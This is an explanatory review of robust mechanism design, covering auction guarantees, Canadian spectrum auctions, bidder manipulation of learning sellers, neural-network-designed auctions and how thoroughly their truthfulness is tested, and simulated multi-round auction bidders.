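A seller who knows that Ann's and Ben's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100 does best with a second-price auction and a reserve, or minimum price, of $50. The seller earns $41.67 on average, against $33.33 without the reserve, so knowing the distribution is worth $8.33, although the item goes unsold a quarter of the time.

*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) reviews how large this loss can become. If n bidders' values come independently from the same unknown distribution, and that distribution meets a common condition called regularity, a second-price auction without a reserve earns at least 1 − 1/n of what the best auction for that distribution would earn. This guarantees half with two bidders and 90% with ten. The proof uses a 1996 theorem by Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer, who showed that attracting one more bidder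 is worth at least as much to the seller as setting the best possible reserve.

With two bidders, the guarantee rises to 71.5% for a narrower family that includes the uniform, normal and exponential distributions. Over all regular distributions, no auction can guarantee more than 55.6%, and the best one known guarantees 52.5%. The standard auction's guarantee falls as more units are sold. With k units and n bidders who want one each, it is 1 − k/n, which is only a third for two licences and three bidders. These are worst cases, and the loss in the uniform example is only 20%.

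In an auction, a designer can ensure that the item goes to whoever values it most without knowing the distribution of values, because charging winners for the bids they displace achieves this for every combination of values. Trade between a buyer and a seller is harder. Hartline describes a rule that tosses a coin to decide which of the two names a take-it-or-leave-it price. This rule always captures at least half of the gains that the best rule fitted to the distribution would capture, and it captures 89% in Erika and Peter's piano sale. No rule that asks both sides for their values and rewards honesty can guarantee any fixed share of those gains without knowing the distribution. The coin-toss rule does better because Erika and Peter use what they know about each other, so the designer needs to know nothing. However, the result then depends partly on their beliefs, since a proposer who misjudges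 the other side will name a bad price.

### Estimating values from behaviour

To do better than the worst case, many designers estimate values from participants' past behavior. In Ann and Ben's first-price auction, both bid half their value, so a bid of $40 implies a value of $80. With n bidders, the designer multiplies the bid by n/(n − 1), as *Ensemble Learning with Statistical and Structural Models* (2020) does. This works only if the bidders are in equilibrium. If Ann cautiously bids 60% of her $80 value, the designer sees a bid of $48 and estimates her value at $96.

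Field data rarely show how large such errors are, because nobody outside the firm knows the true value. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could measure them because they assigned the values themselves. Their 120 subjects, in groups of five, bid in 1,500 simulated advertising auctions over 25 minutes. The players never settled into equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often as the session went on. Methods that assume equilibrium estimated the players' values no more accurately than a method that assumes only that bidders do nearly as well as they would have with the best fixed bid. All the methods did reasonably well for players with high values and badly for players with low ones, who kept overbidding. The lowest-value players made less than half the profit that the best fixed bid would have earned them.

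Past rules can also hide information a designer needs. A seller whose reserve was $50 cannot tell whether the people who stayed away would have paid $45 or $5, a problem that *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) addresses. *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions* (2026) assumes only that bidders never bid above their value and take later auctions into account, so it estimates a range for the distribution of values instead of a single distribution. Predicting the effect of reserves that change over time would still require the equilibrium assumptions the method was designed to avoid. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses language models for the estimation and assumes that buyers' values stay the same when the seller changes its reserve policy.

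Revealed-preference methods infer what people want from what they choose. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2026) considers a designer who sees only participants' actions. The designer tries a rule, records the response and solves a set of linear inequalities to check whether any plausible preferences would make that response the best for the group. It then adjusts the rule to bring the response closer to passing this test. The designer doesn't need to estimate anyone's values, but the conclusion that the final rule makes self-interest serve the group holds only if participants play an equilibrium. The designer also has to try out its rules on the participants it wants to learn about.

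Regulators can also ask participants directly. Canada's industry department consults on how much of the population each radio licence holder must serve. Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* that incumbents often shape the result of these consultations. They proposed letting bidders choose their own obligations in the auction, and used past bids to predict what would happen.

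### Canada's 3800 MHz auction

The December 2025 study uses the public round-by-round bids from a 2023 auction in which 20 bidders won 4,099 licences. In each round, bidders stated how many blocks of spectrum they wanted in each area at the current price. Prices rose by 10% to 20% in areas where demand exceeded supply, and the auction ended once demand no longer exceeded supply in any area. Bidders could see total demand but not one another's bids.

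Jalili Shani and colleagues assumed that in every round a bidder picks the package that would earn it most at current prices, without thinking about later rounds. If a firm asks for three blocks at $10 each and two at $12, the third block must be worth between $10 and $12 to it. A linear program (an optimisation with linear constraints) combined thousands of such comparisons and allowed extra value for certain combinations of areas. The program covered only packages the firm had bid for and returned the lowest values consistent with the bids.

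Some real bidders dropped a product and later came back for it, which the assumption rules out. The researchers smoothed these reversals out of the data before estimating, and noted that such reversals typically reflect strategic or forward-looking bidding.

They then reran the auction with simulated bidders who had the estimated values. Of the five operators they compared, Bell, Rogers, Vidéotron and Bragg won exactly the same licences as in the real auction, and TELUS came close. Simulated revenue was C$1.90 billion, 6% below the actual C$2.03 billion. When they did the same for a 2021 auction, simulated revenue was 10% too low. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used the same bids to estimate the values and to check them. Jalili Shani and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to model that one auction, not to predict others.

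For the counterfactual, the researchers split every licence into low, medium and high versions. Buyers of the high version had five years to reach the coverage normally due after 20. The high version's price rose only when demand for that version alone exceeded supply, while the low version's price rose whenever combined demand for all three exceeded supply. Licences with stricter commitments therefore tended to become cheaper than those with lax ones. The researchers estimated building costs from a US price catalogue, a register of existing towers and an assumption of 20,000 people per tower, and ran four cost scenarios with the five operators.

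| | Standard auction, five operators | With coverage choices |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | C$1.46 billion | C$1.21–1.24 billion |
| Share of licences with medium or high obligations | none offered | about 20% |
| Extra people covered within five years | – | 3.3 million |
| Operators' extra building costs | – | C$152 million on average |

By Jalili Shani and colleagues' own totals, the government would lose about C$234 million in revenue and operators would spend about C$152 million more on building, yet they describe the lost revenue as the smaller amount. Their estimate of the number of people covered is also the same in all four scenarios, even though the number of medium and high licences changes.

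The study predicts how cooperative bidders would respond to the new rule but does not search for exploits. A firm that expected the government to forgive missed deadlines could buy the cheaper high version and build slowly. The simulated bidders cannot do this, and they cannot hold back demand to keep prices down, as Clara does.

### Bidders who know that the seller is learning

Suppose Clara wanted two licences in last year's auction but bid for only one. A designer who assumes she bid straightforwardly will conclude that she has no use for a second. Her exploit removes the evidence that would have led the designer to look for it, and makes the designer more confident in the assumed distribution of values.

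*How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?* (Tang and Zeng, 2016) analyses how much bidders can gain by misleading a seller who repeatedly runs the revenue-maximising auction and uses past bids to estimate each bidder's distribution of values. Put in dollars, two bidders, Ann and Ben, each earn $8.33 on average if both bid honestly. If Ben instead always bids a few cents, the seller concludes that the item is worth only that much to him and offers it to Ann at $50, the best price for her distribution. She declines half the time, and Ben then gets the item for almost nothing, so his average profit is almost $25.

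Ann can do the same. In equilibrium, both bid as if their values lay between $25 and $50. The seller responds with a reserve of $25, which never excludes anyone, and earns $33.33. It would have earned the same without any estimate, so it loses the whole $8.33 that knowing the distribution was worth. Tang and Zeng proved more generally that when bidders act this way, the optimal auction earns no more than a first-price auction. They grant that the model assumes bidders can reason in demanding ways, but reply that bidders could learn such behaviour over time. AI agents that bid around the clock would have plenty of opportunity to learn it.

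Bidders can also distort what a seller believes about their rivals. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) describes an advertising platform that gives new entrants a generous starting score. A patient incumbent could bid low and let an entrant win for a while, so that the platform sees the entrant's real performance and lowers its score.

Some rules remove the incentive to fake a distribution. One, from *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms* (Deng, Guan and colleagues, 2025), charges each buyer an entry fee that depends only on what the other buyers report. When all buyers share the same unknown distribution, the seller can collect the full value of the item on average. When their distributions differ, the guarantee is much weaker. For two buyers, one version ensures at least the smaller of 1/48 of that full value and twice the revenue of a second-price auction. Deng and colleagues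 also proved that no rule of this kind can improve on their guarantee by more than a constant factor.

### Private information beyond values

A participant's type can include more than what the items are worth to it, such as its budget and existing assets. The Canadian model has no budgets, so a firm that stopped bidding because its credit ran out looks the same as one that thought the price too high. The two would respond very differently to a rule that let winners pay in instalments. TELUS's existing network let it meet stricter obligations at no extra cost in every scenario. The researchers could see this advantage in a public register of towers, but they could not see the firms' plans or finances.

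Side contracts can defeat a rule that no single bidder can manipulate. If Ann and Ben compete in a second-price auction, the winner pays $33.33 on average. If they agree that the one with the lower value will stay away, the winner pays nothing and they can share the saving. Common ownership has the same effect without an agreement, and real bidders have used it.

The proof that honest bidding is best can also fail for a single bidder who holds positions in other markets, because it assumes that she cares only about the item and its price. Suppose the item is worth $30 to Ann, and she also holds a contract that pays her half of whatever price the auction produces. If she loses, a higher bid raises the price and so her payment from the contract. If Ben's value is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $100, her best bid is about $53, and it earns her $4.08 more on average than an honest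 one. A designer can require bidders to declare such holdings, but must first think to ask about them.

### What participants do not know

Participants lack most of this information about one another, so their searches also rely on guesses. Clara's single bid raises her profit on average but lowers it 18% of the time, when both rivals have low values. If she believes their values run up to $100 but they actually stop at $30, she would have won both licences cheaply by bidding honestly, and her single bid costs her $30 on average.

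Participants may not know their own values precisely either. Nisan and Noti told half of their players what a click was worth to them and left the rest to work it out from their earnings. Under the payment rule that search engines commonly use, the players who weren't told gave up more profit than those who were. None of the 60 players under that rule earned more by varying their bids than they would have with the best fixed bid.

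Designers have some control over how much participants can learn. *Auction Design with Data-Driven Misspecifications* (2021) shows that a naive bidder who sees only some of the past bids may think rivals bid higher or lower than they do, depending on which bids the auctioneer publishes. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) analyses an auctioneer that mixes fake bids into its reports. The market then looks more competitive than it is, and a bidder who trusts the reports bids more. A public regulator could hardly publish fake bids, but it can publish less information, as Canada did by showing only total demand.

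Such secrecy works best against strategies that need an accurate forecast of rivals. Ann's contract gives her a reason to bid at least a little above $30 under almost any belief about Ben. Each extra dollar she bids earns her 50 cents whenever he outbids her, and a small increase seldom makes her win at a price she regrets. She needs information about Ben only to decide how far above $30 to bid.

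## Computer experiments: learned auctions tested with more and less search

Simulations let researchers study search separately from the problem of learning about bidders. When researchers draw every bidder's values from a distribution they chose, they know as much about the bidders as any designer could, so whether they find an exploit depends on how they search for it. Auctions designed by neural networks are a useful test case because researchers have searched the same auctions repeatedly, with different methods and amounts of computing time.

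The first was RegretNet, by Dütting and colleagues. Myerson worked out the revenue-maximising auction for a single item in 1981, but in January 2026 *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* still listed the case of two bidders and two items as unsolved. The hard part is raising as much money as possible while keeping the auction truthful, meaning that honest bidding is best for each bidder whatever the others do. An older method solves the problem on a coarse grid of values by linear programming. With two bidders, three items and five possible values per item, it took 69 hours, while RegretNet took just over nine hours and ended with lower regret.

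### How a network learns an auction

RegretNet has two networks, which both take all the bids as input. The first gives each bidder a probability of winning each item, and its last layer keeps the probabilities for an item from adding up to more than one. The second gives each bidder a fraction between 0 and 1, and the bidder pays that fraction of its reported value for its expected winnings. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than those winnings are worth to it.

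Nothing in this structure rewards honesty, so that has to come from training. The network sees large samples of honest bids and adjusts itself to raise a score:

score = revenue − Σ λᵢ × (regret of bidder i) − a further penalty on squared regret

The weight λᵢ grows as long as bidder i has some regret left, so training penalizes the network more and more heavily if it leaves opportunities to gain by lying.

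To calculate regret, the computer searches for the false bids that would earn a bidder the most profit. It uses gradient ascent, starting from a random set of bids. It works out how a slight change to each bid would affect the bidder's profit, moves all the bids a small step in the profitable direction, and repeats. The search ends at bids that no small change would improve, but very different bids might earn more. The usual remedy is to start from many random points and keep the best result.

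The regret reported for a learned auction is therefore the regret that the researchers' search found. Later teams built new networks and chose their own search settings. ALGnet trains a second network to play the lying bidder. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) introduced RegretFormer, which uses the attention layers familiar from language models. *Bridging the Gap* tested each auction with the searches used for the others. The table gives the regret found with three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder.

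| Auction | RegretNet's search (1,000 starts, 2,000 steps) | ALGnet's search (300 starts, 300 much smaller steps) | RegretFormer's search (1 start, 1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

RegretNet's search takes over 20 times as many steps as ALGnet's, and it found more regret in two of the three auctions. But in RegretFormer, ALGnet's search found almost 14 times as much, apparently because its smaller steps could follow a more rugged search landscape. No search was strongest on all three auctions, so a designer could not have picked the strongest one for each by counting steps.

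### More hours or a better method

The researchers then took ALGnet with five bidders and ten items and searched it for longer and longer.

| Search | Hours | Regret found |
|---|---|---|
| 300 starts, 100 steps | 3.0 | 0.00015 |
| 300 starts, 300 steps (ALGnet's own setting) | 9.1 | 0.00261 |
| 300 starts, 500 steps | 15.2 | 0.00481 |
| 300 starts, 1,000 steps | 31.3 | 0.00510 |
| 1,000 starts, 2,000 steps | 216.9 | 0.00524 |
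| Guided search, 11 starts | 1.19 | 0.00525 |

The longest search found 35 times as much regret as the shortest. Most of the increase came in the first 15 hours, and searching 14 times as long added only 9% more. The auction would have looked almost perfectly truthful to a designer who stopped at three hours, with no sign in the result that a longer search would find more regret.

The last row comes from a guided search, which first changes one bid at a time, as described earlier. It then starts gradient ascent from the ten best single-item lies and from one set of bids that combines them all. These 11 starting points did as well as 1,000 random ones in less than a hundredth of the time.

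The comparison with ALGnet's own setting matters most for a contest between a designer and a participant. A designer who used that setting would have searched for nine hours and found half of what a participant using guided search could find in 1.2 hours. The participant's real task is smaller still, because the hours in the table cover 10,000 test auctions. At the same rate, a participant who knows its own values could test a thousand guesses about its rivals' bids in about seven minutes.

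For the three-bidder version of ALGnet, the network's own search ran for two hours and found a regret of 0.00156. A quicker check, changing one bid at a time, took about five minutes and found a regret of 0.00217, so the two-hour search had missed even the best lie about a single item.

Tests on smaller auctions would not have revealed the problem. With two items, the researchers could try every pair of bids on a grid of 1,000 prices per item. For five bidders this took 86 hours and gave a regret of 0.00039. ALGnet's search had found 0.00038, and the guided search found the same value in nine minutes. ALGnet's search was accurate in the auctions small enough to check this way, but it failed in larger ones.

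An exhaustive search is infeasible with ten items, so 0.00525 is the highest value anyone has found and may not be the maximum. The longest search and the guided search nearly agree, which is reassuring, but both rely on gradient ascent and could miss the same higher value.

### RegretFormer's hidden regret

*Bridging the Gap* also applied the guided search to the other networks.

| Auction | Regret found by its own search | Regret found by guided search | Revenue if all bid honestly |
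|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet, 3 bidders, 10 items | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet, 3 bidders, 10 items | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer, 3 bidders, 10 items | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |
| RegretNet, 5 bidders, 10 items | 0.00472 | 0.00525 | 6.76 |
| ALGnet, 5 bidders, 10 items | 0.00248 | 0.00519 | 6.74 |

RegretNet's own search was the most thorough, and more search left its measured regret unchanged with three bidders and raised it by 11% with five. RegretFormer's regret rose about 71-fold according to the table in *Bridging the Gap*, although the paper's text says over 40. If each item were worth up to $100, that regret would go from 52 cents to $36.58. In a two-bidder, two-item version trained to a stricter limit with Ivanov and colleagues' method, regret rose more than 450-fold, from 0.00004 to 0.01831. A fourth network, CITransNet, which also uses information about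 the bidders and items, went from 0.00024 to 0.00482 in a three-bidder, ten-item auction with a different distribution of values.

RegretFormer needed more searching than the other learned auctions. The researchers added 240 random or randomly altered starting points to the 11 guided ones because the gain from lying varied so irregularly from one possible lie to another.

Ivanov and colleagues tested each network with lies that worked against another network, and they also trained further networks to imitate the finished ones, but neither check exposed the problem. Their training method may have helped to cause it. The designer sets a "regret budget", a cap on regret as a share of revenue, and training then raises revenue until it has used the whole budget. But the budget counts only the regret that the training search finds. If the search misses a profitable lie, the network can keep the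 extra revenue without using any of the budget, so training favours auctions whose flaws the search misses. The same could happen to a regulator who repeatedly adjusts a rule until simulated participants stop finding exploits, so the final test needs a search that was not used in the design.

All these figures are calculated with hindsight about rivals' bids, so a real bidder could not collect the whole 0.366 in RegretFormer's auction. They also don't measure how much the seller would lose, because revenue was calculated assuming honest bids. Curry, Fan and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey, *Automated Mechanism Design*, that even a small regret can cause a much larger change in bidding. For example, in an earlier experiment by Curry and colleagues on a learned auction with one bidder and two items, the most profitable bid was often far from the honest one, although lying never gained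 the bidder more than 0.014 in the cases they plotted.

### Guarantees in place of search

The earliest of several attempts to replace the search with a guarantee was the 2020 certificate of Curry and colleagues, the upper bound on regret described earlier. They acknowledge that the modified networks it requires did worse than the original RegretNet on both revenue and regret. With two bidders and two items, the certified regret averaged 0.011 to 0.017, and revenue was 0.87 to 0.88, compared with 0.83 for the best auction that sells the items separately. Computing one certificate took about five seconds with two items and 161 seconds with three. The certificates also showed a regret of about 0.1 for a few combinations of values, roughly ten times the average, which is a reason not to rely on averages.

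Maor Lotan, Talgam-Cohen and Romano (2024), in *Conformalized Strategy-Proof Auctions*, developed a statistical check for these rare large violations. In their run of RegretNet with two bidders and three items, regret averaged 0.011 over 10,000 test auctions but reached 0.164 in the worst one. Their method trains a second network to predict an auction's regret from the bids. It then compares the predictions with the regret computed in another 10,000 auctions and sets a margin that covers 99% of the prediction errors. The seller holds the auction only if the predicted regret plus the margin is below a chosen limit. The chance that an auction passes this test while its regret exceeds the limit is then at most 1%.

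With three bidders, five items and a limit of 0.055, the rule accepted 93% of auctions. The accepted auctions earned 2.67 on average, compared with 2.93 without the rule, a loss of 9%. With two bidders, the loss was 1% to 2%. The seller would need another way to sell the items in the 6% to 11% of auctions that the rule rejected.

The guarantee has two weaknesses when participants are good at searching for profitable lies. The regret used to set the margin comes from gradient ascent, so the rule limits only the regret that this search can find. An auction like RegretFormer's could pass with its worst flaws undetected. The guarantee also assumes that new bids come from the same distribution as earlier ones, but a participant who has found a profitable lie will change its bids. Maor Lotan and colleagues list shifts in bidding among the method's limitations.

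### Auctions that are truthful by construction

A designer can avoid the problem by offering each bidder a menu, a list of packages with prices that depend only on the other bidders' bids. The bidder's own bid only determines which option it gets from the menu, so lying can't get it a better one. However, two bidders may pick the same item, and this is hard to prevent.

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) trains a network to write menus that rarely oversell an item, then removes the remaining conflicts by changing prices. It uses integer programs to check a grid of possible bids, and raises the price of any option that would oversell an item until the bidder prefers another. To cover the bids between grid points, it calculates how fast the network's menus can change as bids change and adds a safety margin based on that rate. This proves that the auction is truthful for every possible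 bid. With two bidders and two items, shortcuts cut the yes-or-no variables in each program from 548,866 to an average of 28, but the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items.

The table gives average revenue with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last column shows the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer, neither of which is truthful.

| Bidders, items | Items sold separately | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer |
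|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.833 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 2, 5 | 2.083 | 2.310 | 2.437 |
| 3, 3 | 1.592 | 1.675 | 1.681 |
| 3, 5 | 2.657 | 3.124 | 2.651 |

Requiring truthfulness reduced revenue by at most about 5% in these cases, and in the largest one GemNet earned the most. RegretNet probably earned only 2.651 there because it was poorly trained, since Maor Lotan and colleagues' version earned 2.93, still less than GemNet. Wang and colleagues also tested GemNet with eight bidders for two items, and with two bidders who each wanted only one of ten items.

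The gap overstates the cost, because some of the revenue in the last column comes from regret. In one test with three bidders and a single item, a truthful auction can earn at most 2.368, according to Myerson's theory. GemNet earned 2.346. RegretNet or RegretFormer appeared to earn 2.531, which is possible only because the auction was not truthful.

Maor Lotan and colleagues report a much larger revenue loss from truthfulness, about 45% with two bidders and two items. That figure looks like a mistake. They list 0.42 as the revenue from selling the two items separately, but 0.42 is the revenue from one item. Their figure for AMenuNet, an earlier truthful design, is also half of the 0.863 that Wang and colleagues measured. Using 0.863 reduces the gap between AMenuNet and Maor Lotan and colleagues' method to about 6%.

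Checking truthfulness is simpler when only one item is for sale. An auction is then truthful if a winner never loses by raising its bid and always pays the lowest bid that would still have won. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) trains very small networks, with two layers of 20 units, and uses integer programs to look for any case where a higher bid turns a winner into a loser. If there is none, the proof covers all combinations of bids, whereas each of the 2020 certificates covered only one. Otherwise, the solver returns the case as an example for further training. If the flaw persists, another program raises the price the bidder has to meet.

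Their auctions earned within 0.26% of a theoretical ceiling with two bidders and within 0.87% with five. A version of RegretNet that they made truthful in the same way fell short of the ceiling by 2.7% with two bidders and 2.8% with five. With five bidders, it earned less than an ordinary second-price auction with the best reserve price, which fell 2.4% short. Checking these five-bidder RegretNets took 21 to 100 minutes.

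Guo and colleagues also propose using the technique to audit existing mechanisms, by training a small network to imitate the rules and then verifying the network. This is riskier than verifying an auction that the network itself will run. In their experiments, the small networks often passed verification even though the original rules were not truthful, because a small network smooths over fine detail. That suits someone designing a new auction, but an auditor could miss an exploit that lies in the detail.

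### Simple bidders and one sealed bid

Most of these experiments use the simplest kind of bidder. In Ivanov and colleagues' work, for example, a bidder's value for a set of items is always the sum of its values for each item, and those values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. This leaves out bidders like a telephone company that needs neighbouring licences to build a network. Dütting and colleagues designed a neural network for bidders with a separate value for every package, but only for small numbers of items. Guo and colleagues used more realistic values, including values correlated across bidders and distributions drawn from eBay, Ethereum and electricity-market data, but only for auctions of identical items in which each bidder wants one.

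The designer in these experiments also knows far more than a real one. Curry and colleagues used 600,000 sets of values for training, and Maor Lotan and colleagues used 700,000. The survey by Curry, Fan and colleagues notes that most work in the field assumes easy access to at least hundreds of thousands of samples. An advertising platform might collect that many, but a government selling a band of spectrum once will not.

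Each bidder in these auctions submits one sealed bid, and the search changes one bidder's bid while the others stay honest. Bidders cannot signal to rivals, react to earlier rounds or agree to lie together. The proofs of truthfulness don't cover such agreements either.

According to the survey, no important auction in the field was known to use the most general of these methods, although Yahoo earned millions of dollars more by optimising a single parameter of its advertising auctions. The evidence on learned auctions therefore comes entirely from simulated bidders, and nobody has yet observed what paying participants would find in one.

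## Computer experiments: simulated bidders in spectrum auctions

Unlike the learned auctions, spectrum auctions usually run over many rounds, and bidders can change their requests as prices rise. Canada's 2014 auction of 700 MHz licences took 108 rounds over 22 business days, according to *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026). A strategy has to specify a bid for every situation that might arise during the auction. This makes the game so large that researchers have had to shrink either the auction or the range of strategies they allow.

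### The rules of a clock auction

Canada's 3800 MHz sale was a clock auction, in which prices rise round by round until no product has excess demand. A product is a group of similar licences, such as identical blocks of spectrum in one city. Bidders then pay the final prices for the licences they last requested.

Two more rules complicate bidders' choices. Under the activity rule, each licence carries a number of eligibility points, and the total points in a bidder's requests cannot rise from one round to the next. This stops a bidder from waiting and then bidding for a lot at the end. The seller also refuses any drop in a bidder's request that would push demand for a product below supply, so that licences which attracted enough demand do not go unsold. A bidder swapping one product for another needs the points from the licences it gives up, so if the seller grants only part of the drop,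 the bidder can lose licences without having enough points for the ones it wanted.

Economists can rarely solve a spectrum auction on paper. Frank Riedel and Elmar Wolfstetter proved in 2006 that, in one format, ending the auction in the first round is an equilibrium. Their proof covers auctions of a single product with tiny price increases and bidders who know one another's values.

### Two ways to process the same requests

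When several bidders ask to drop licences of the same product at once, the seller may be able to grant only some of the requests. D'Eon and colleagues used simulated bidders to compare two rules for choosing which to grant. Canada's 3500 MHz auction used a "drop-by-bidder" rule, which put the bidders in random order and granted each one's whole request in turn until no excess demand remained. The "drop-by-licence" rule splits every request into single licences and puts those in random order.

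In their simulated auction, two bidders compete for one full licence and four partial licences, each with 60% of the full licence's bandwidth. The simulation starts after several rounds in which each bidder has asked for three partial licences. A partial licence now costs $7.72 million, which works out to $12.9 million for the bandwidth of a full licence. The full licence itself costs $12 million, so both bidders may want to drop two partial licences and pick up the full one.

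If both bidders try to switch to a full licence at once, they ask to drop four partial licences between them, but the seller can grant only two of those drops. Points are proportional to bandwidth, so a bidder that drops only one partial licence doesn't have enough points to bid for a full one.

| Result when both bidders try to switch | Drop-by-bidder | Drop-by-licence |
|---|---|---|
| One bidder switches and the other keeps three partial licences | always | 1 time in 3 |
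| Both end with two partial licences and the full one goes unsold | never | 2 times in 3 |

A simulated bidder loses substantial value when a switch fails. Each bidder needs between 35% and 50% of the spectrum to serve its customers well, and its value for spectrum rises steeply around that share. A completed switch gives it 47% of the spectrum, while a failed switch that leaves it with two partial licences gives it 35%.

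### How the number of types changed the result

Each bidder had 1, 2, 3, 5 or 7 equally likely types, and each type had its own values for the possible packages. D'Eon and colleagues kept five draws of these values for each number of types, discarding any that made a bidder hopelessly weak or the auction too long to simulate. They tested each draw under two rules, with two learning algorithms and ten random starting points, for a total of 1,000 training runs of up to an hour each.

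One algorithm, Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation (MCCFR), keeps a table of every situation a bidder can distinguish and gradually shifts towards the actions that would have earned more. The other, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a neural network to repeat actions that worked well, which lets it generalise to situations that were rare in training. The researchers converted the finished strategies into ones that never randomise, which let them calculate NashConv exactly. They discarded 24 runs with a NashConv above 0.1. Of the remaining 976 runs, 904 had a NashConv of zero.

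A zero here is much stronger evidence than the low regret of the learned auctions, because the computer checked every alternative strategy in the simplified game. Any profitable strategy for a single bidder would have to use something the model leaves out.

With three or more types per bidder, the drop-by-licence rule could produce longer auctions, higher revenue and lower total value for the bidders and the seller together. Under drop-by-bidder, if both bidders switch at the same time, one wins by chance and the auction ends. Under drop-by-licence, switching together will probably leave both short of licences, so the simulated bidders learned never to do it. This often prolonged the auction, and prices rose in the meantime.

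With one type each, the bidders knew each other's values and, in equilibrium, each other's strategies. In most games they could avoid the lottery under either rule, and the two rules gave identical auction lengths and revenue. A designer who tested the rules only on bidders with known values would therefore have concluded that the choice didn't matter. The results for two types were ambiguous, and in three of the five games no equilibrium contained a lottery. Adding types takes more computing, but these games stayed small. A bidder had to distinguish 10 to 100 situations with one type and 500 to 700 with seven.

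Seven types still only coarsely represent what a telephone company might privately know. The experiment shows that the ranking of the rules depends on private information, but it doesn't show how many types are needed for a reliable ranking.

Many of the games had several equilibria, and d'Eon and colleagues would have reached very different conclusions had they examined only one per game. They advise designers to consider the whole range of equilibria and not to treat the most frequent simulated outcome as the most likely, since the choice of algorithm affects which equilibria appear.

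The researchers also simulated straightforward bidders, who ignore later rounds. These bidders act the same way under both rules, so the auctions were equally long. They often collided under drop-by-licence and left a licence unsold, so drop-by-bidder earned more revenue. Straightforward bidding was not an equilibrium, with a NashConv between 0.18 and 3.10 in the seven-type games. Simulation takes less compute when bidders are assumed to be straightforward, but here that assumption reversed which rule earned more revenue.

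### A third bidder

D'Eon and colleagues then added a third bidder and a fifth partial licence. To keep the game manageable, they raised prices four times as fast.

| | Two bidders | Three bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Types per bidder | 1 to 7 | 3 |
| Price increase per round | 5% | 20% |
| Situations to distinguish | 10 to 700 | 8,000 to 40,000 |
| Training time per run | up to 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Rule with higher revenue | drop-by-licence, in many games with 3 or more types | drop-by-bidder |

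In the larger games, drop-by-bidder led to longer auctions, higher revenue and higher total value. This may be because all three bidders can safely try to switch under this rule, so competition continues into the next round. But the price increments and the distribution of values changed along with the number of bidders, so the experiment can't show which change reversed the ranking. A designer who wanted revenue and had tested only the two-bidder auction would have picked the wrong rule for the larger games.

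The checks also became much harder. With an hour allowed for each calculation, the researchers could compute NashConv for only 46 of the 100 MCCFR runs. It was zero in 36 of those and never above 0.03. It is unknown whether the other 54 did as well. PPO mostly failed. In the 37 of its 50 runs that the researchers could check, NashConv was almost always above 3, and in most cases above 10. They had tuned PPO by trying 60 configurations on two-bidder games, and suspected that it would need retuning for the larger ones.

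### What the simulated auction left out

In the two-bidder simulation, a bidder chooses among ten packages. Canada's 600 MHz auction had ten bidders and 15 products, and its 3500 MHz auction had hundreds of products. With 15 products of four licences each, a bidder would choose among about 30 billion packages in every round.

Simulation copes well with complicated rules, such as odd tie-breaks or intricate activity rules. It has more trouble with rules that give bidders more options, because designers have to cut those to make the game solvable. D'Eon and colleagues consider their most significant simplification to be the removal of bids at prices between one round's price and the next. Real rules let a bidder ask to drop a licence at, say, $110 when the price is moving from $100 to $120. Tied bids are processed in random order, so a bidder may be able to avoid the lottery by naming a slightly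 different price from its rival, which the simulated bidders could not do.

The simulation also begins in the middle of the auction, in a position that may not arise if bidders play well from the start. A real bidder can use the early rounds to reach a position that suits it. With many products, it can also keep its eligibility points by requesting licences it doesn't want, then use the points on other products later. The simulation has only two products, which leaves little room for this. D'Eon and colleagues also left out the grace period that often lets bidders regain lost points in the next round. The grace period would have made no difference when both bidders in their example lost points, because the auction would have ended anyway.

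Participants can concentrate on these omitted parts. A company that wants a few licences can study one rule that the designer had no room to model, hold everything else fixed and look for a profitable strategy without solving the whole auction.

Simplifying a game can also create exploits that would not exist in reality. When the researchers imposed an artificial limit on the number of rounds and penalised everyone who reached it, weak bidders could force stronger ones to give up a licence by threatening to keep bidding up to the limit. A designer who trusted that result would have tried to fix a problem that existed only in the model. Restricting bids can instead hide a good strategy. Vitor Bosshard and Sven Seuken showed in 2021 that in some package auctions, bidding only on packages one values is never optimal in equilibrium.

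The rules also change between auctions. Canada changed its activity rule between the 700 MHz and 600 MHz sales, and introduced a cap on each bidder's licences between the 3500 MHz and 3800 MHz sales. Designers and participants both have to repeat at least part of their testing each time.

### A national auction with honest bidders

Simulating honest bidders takes far less computing than training strategic ones, so researchers can simulate them at national scale. In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues simulated most of the US incentive auction of 2016–17, whose published rules ran to 230 pages. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paid television stations $10.05 billion to give up or exchange their broadcasting rights and sold the freed spectrum to wireless carriers for $19.8 billion. The simulations covered 1,813 eligible stations, and the reported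 experiments took more than 60 years of processor time.

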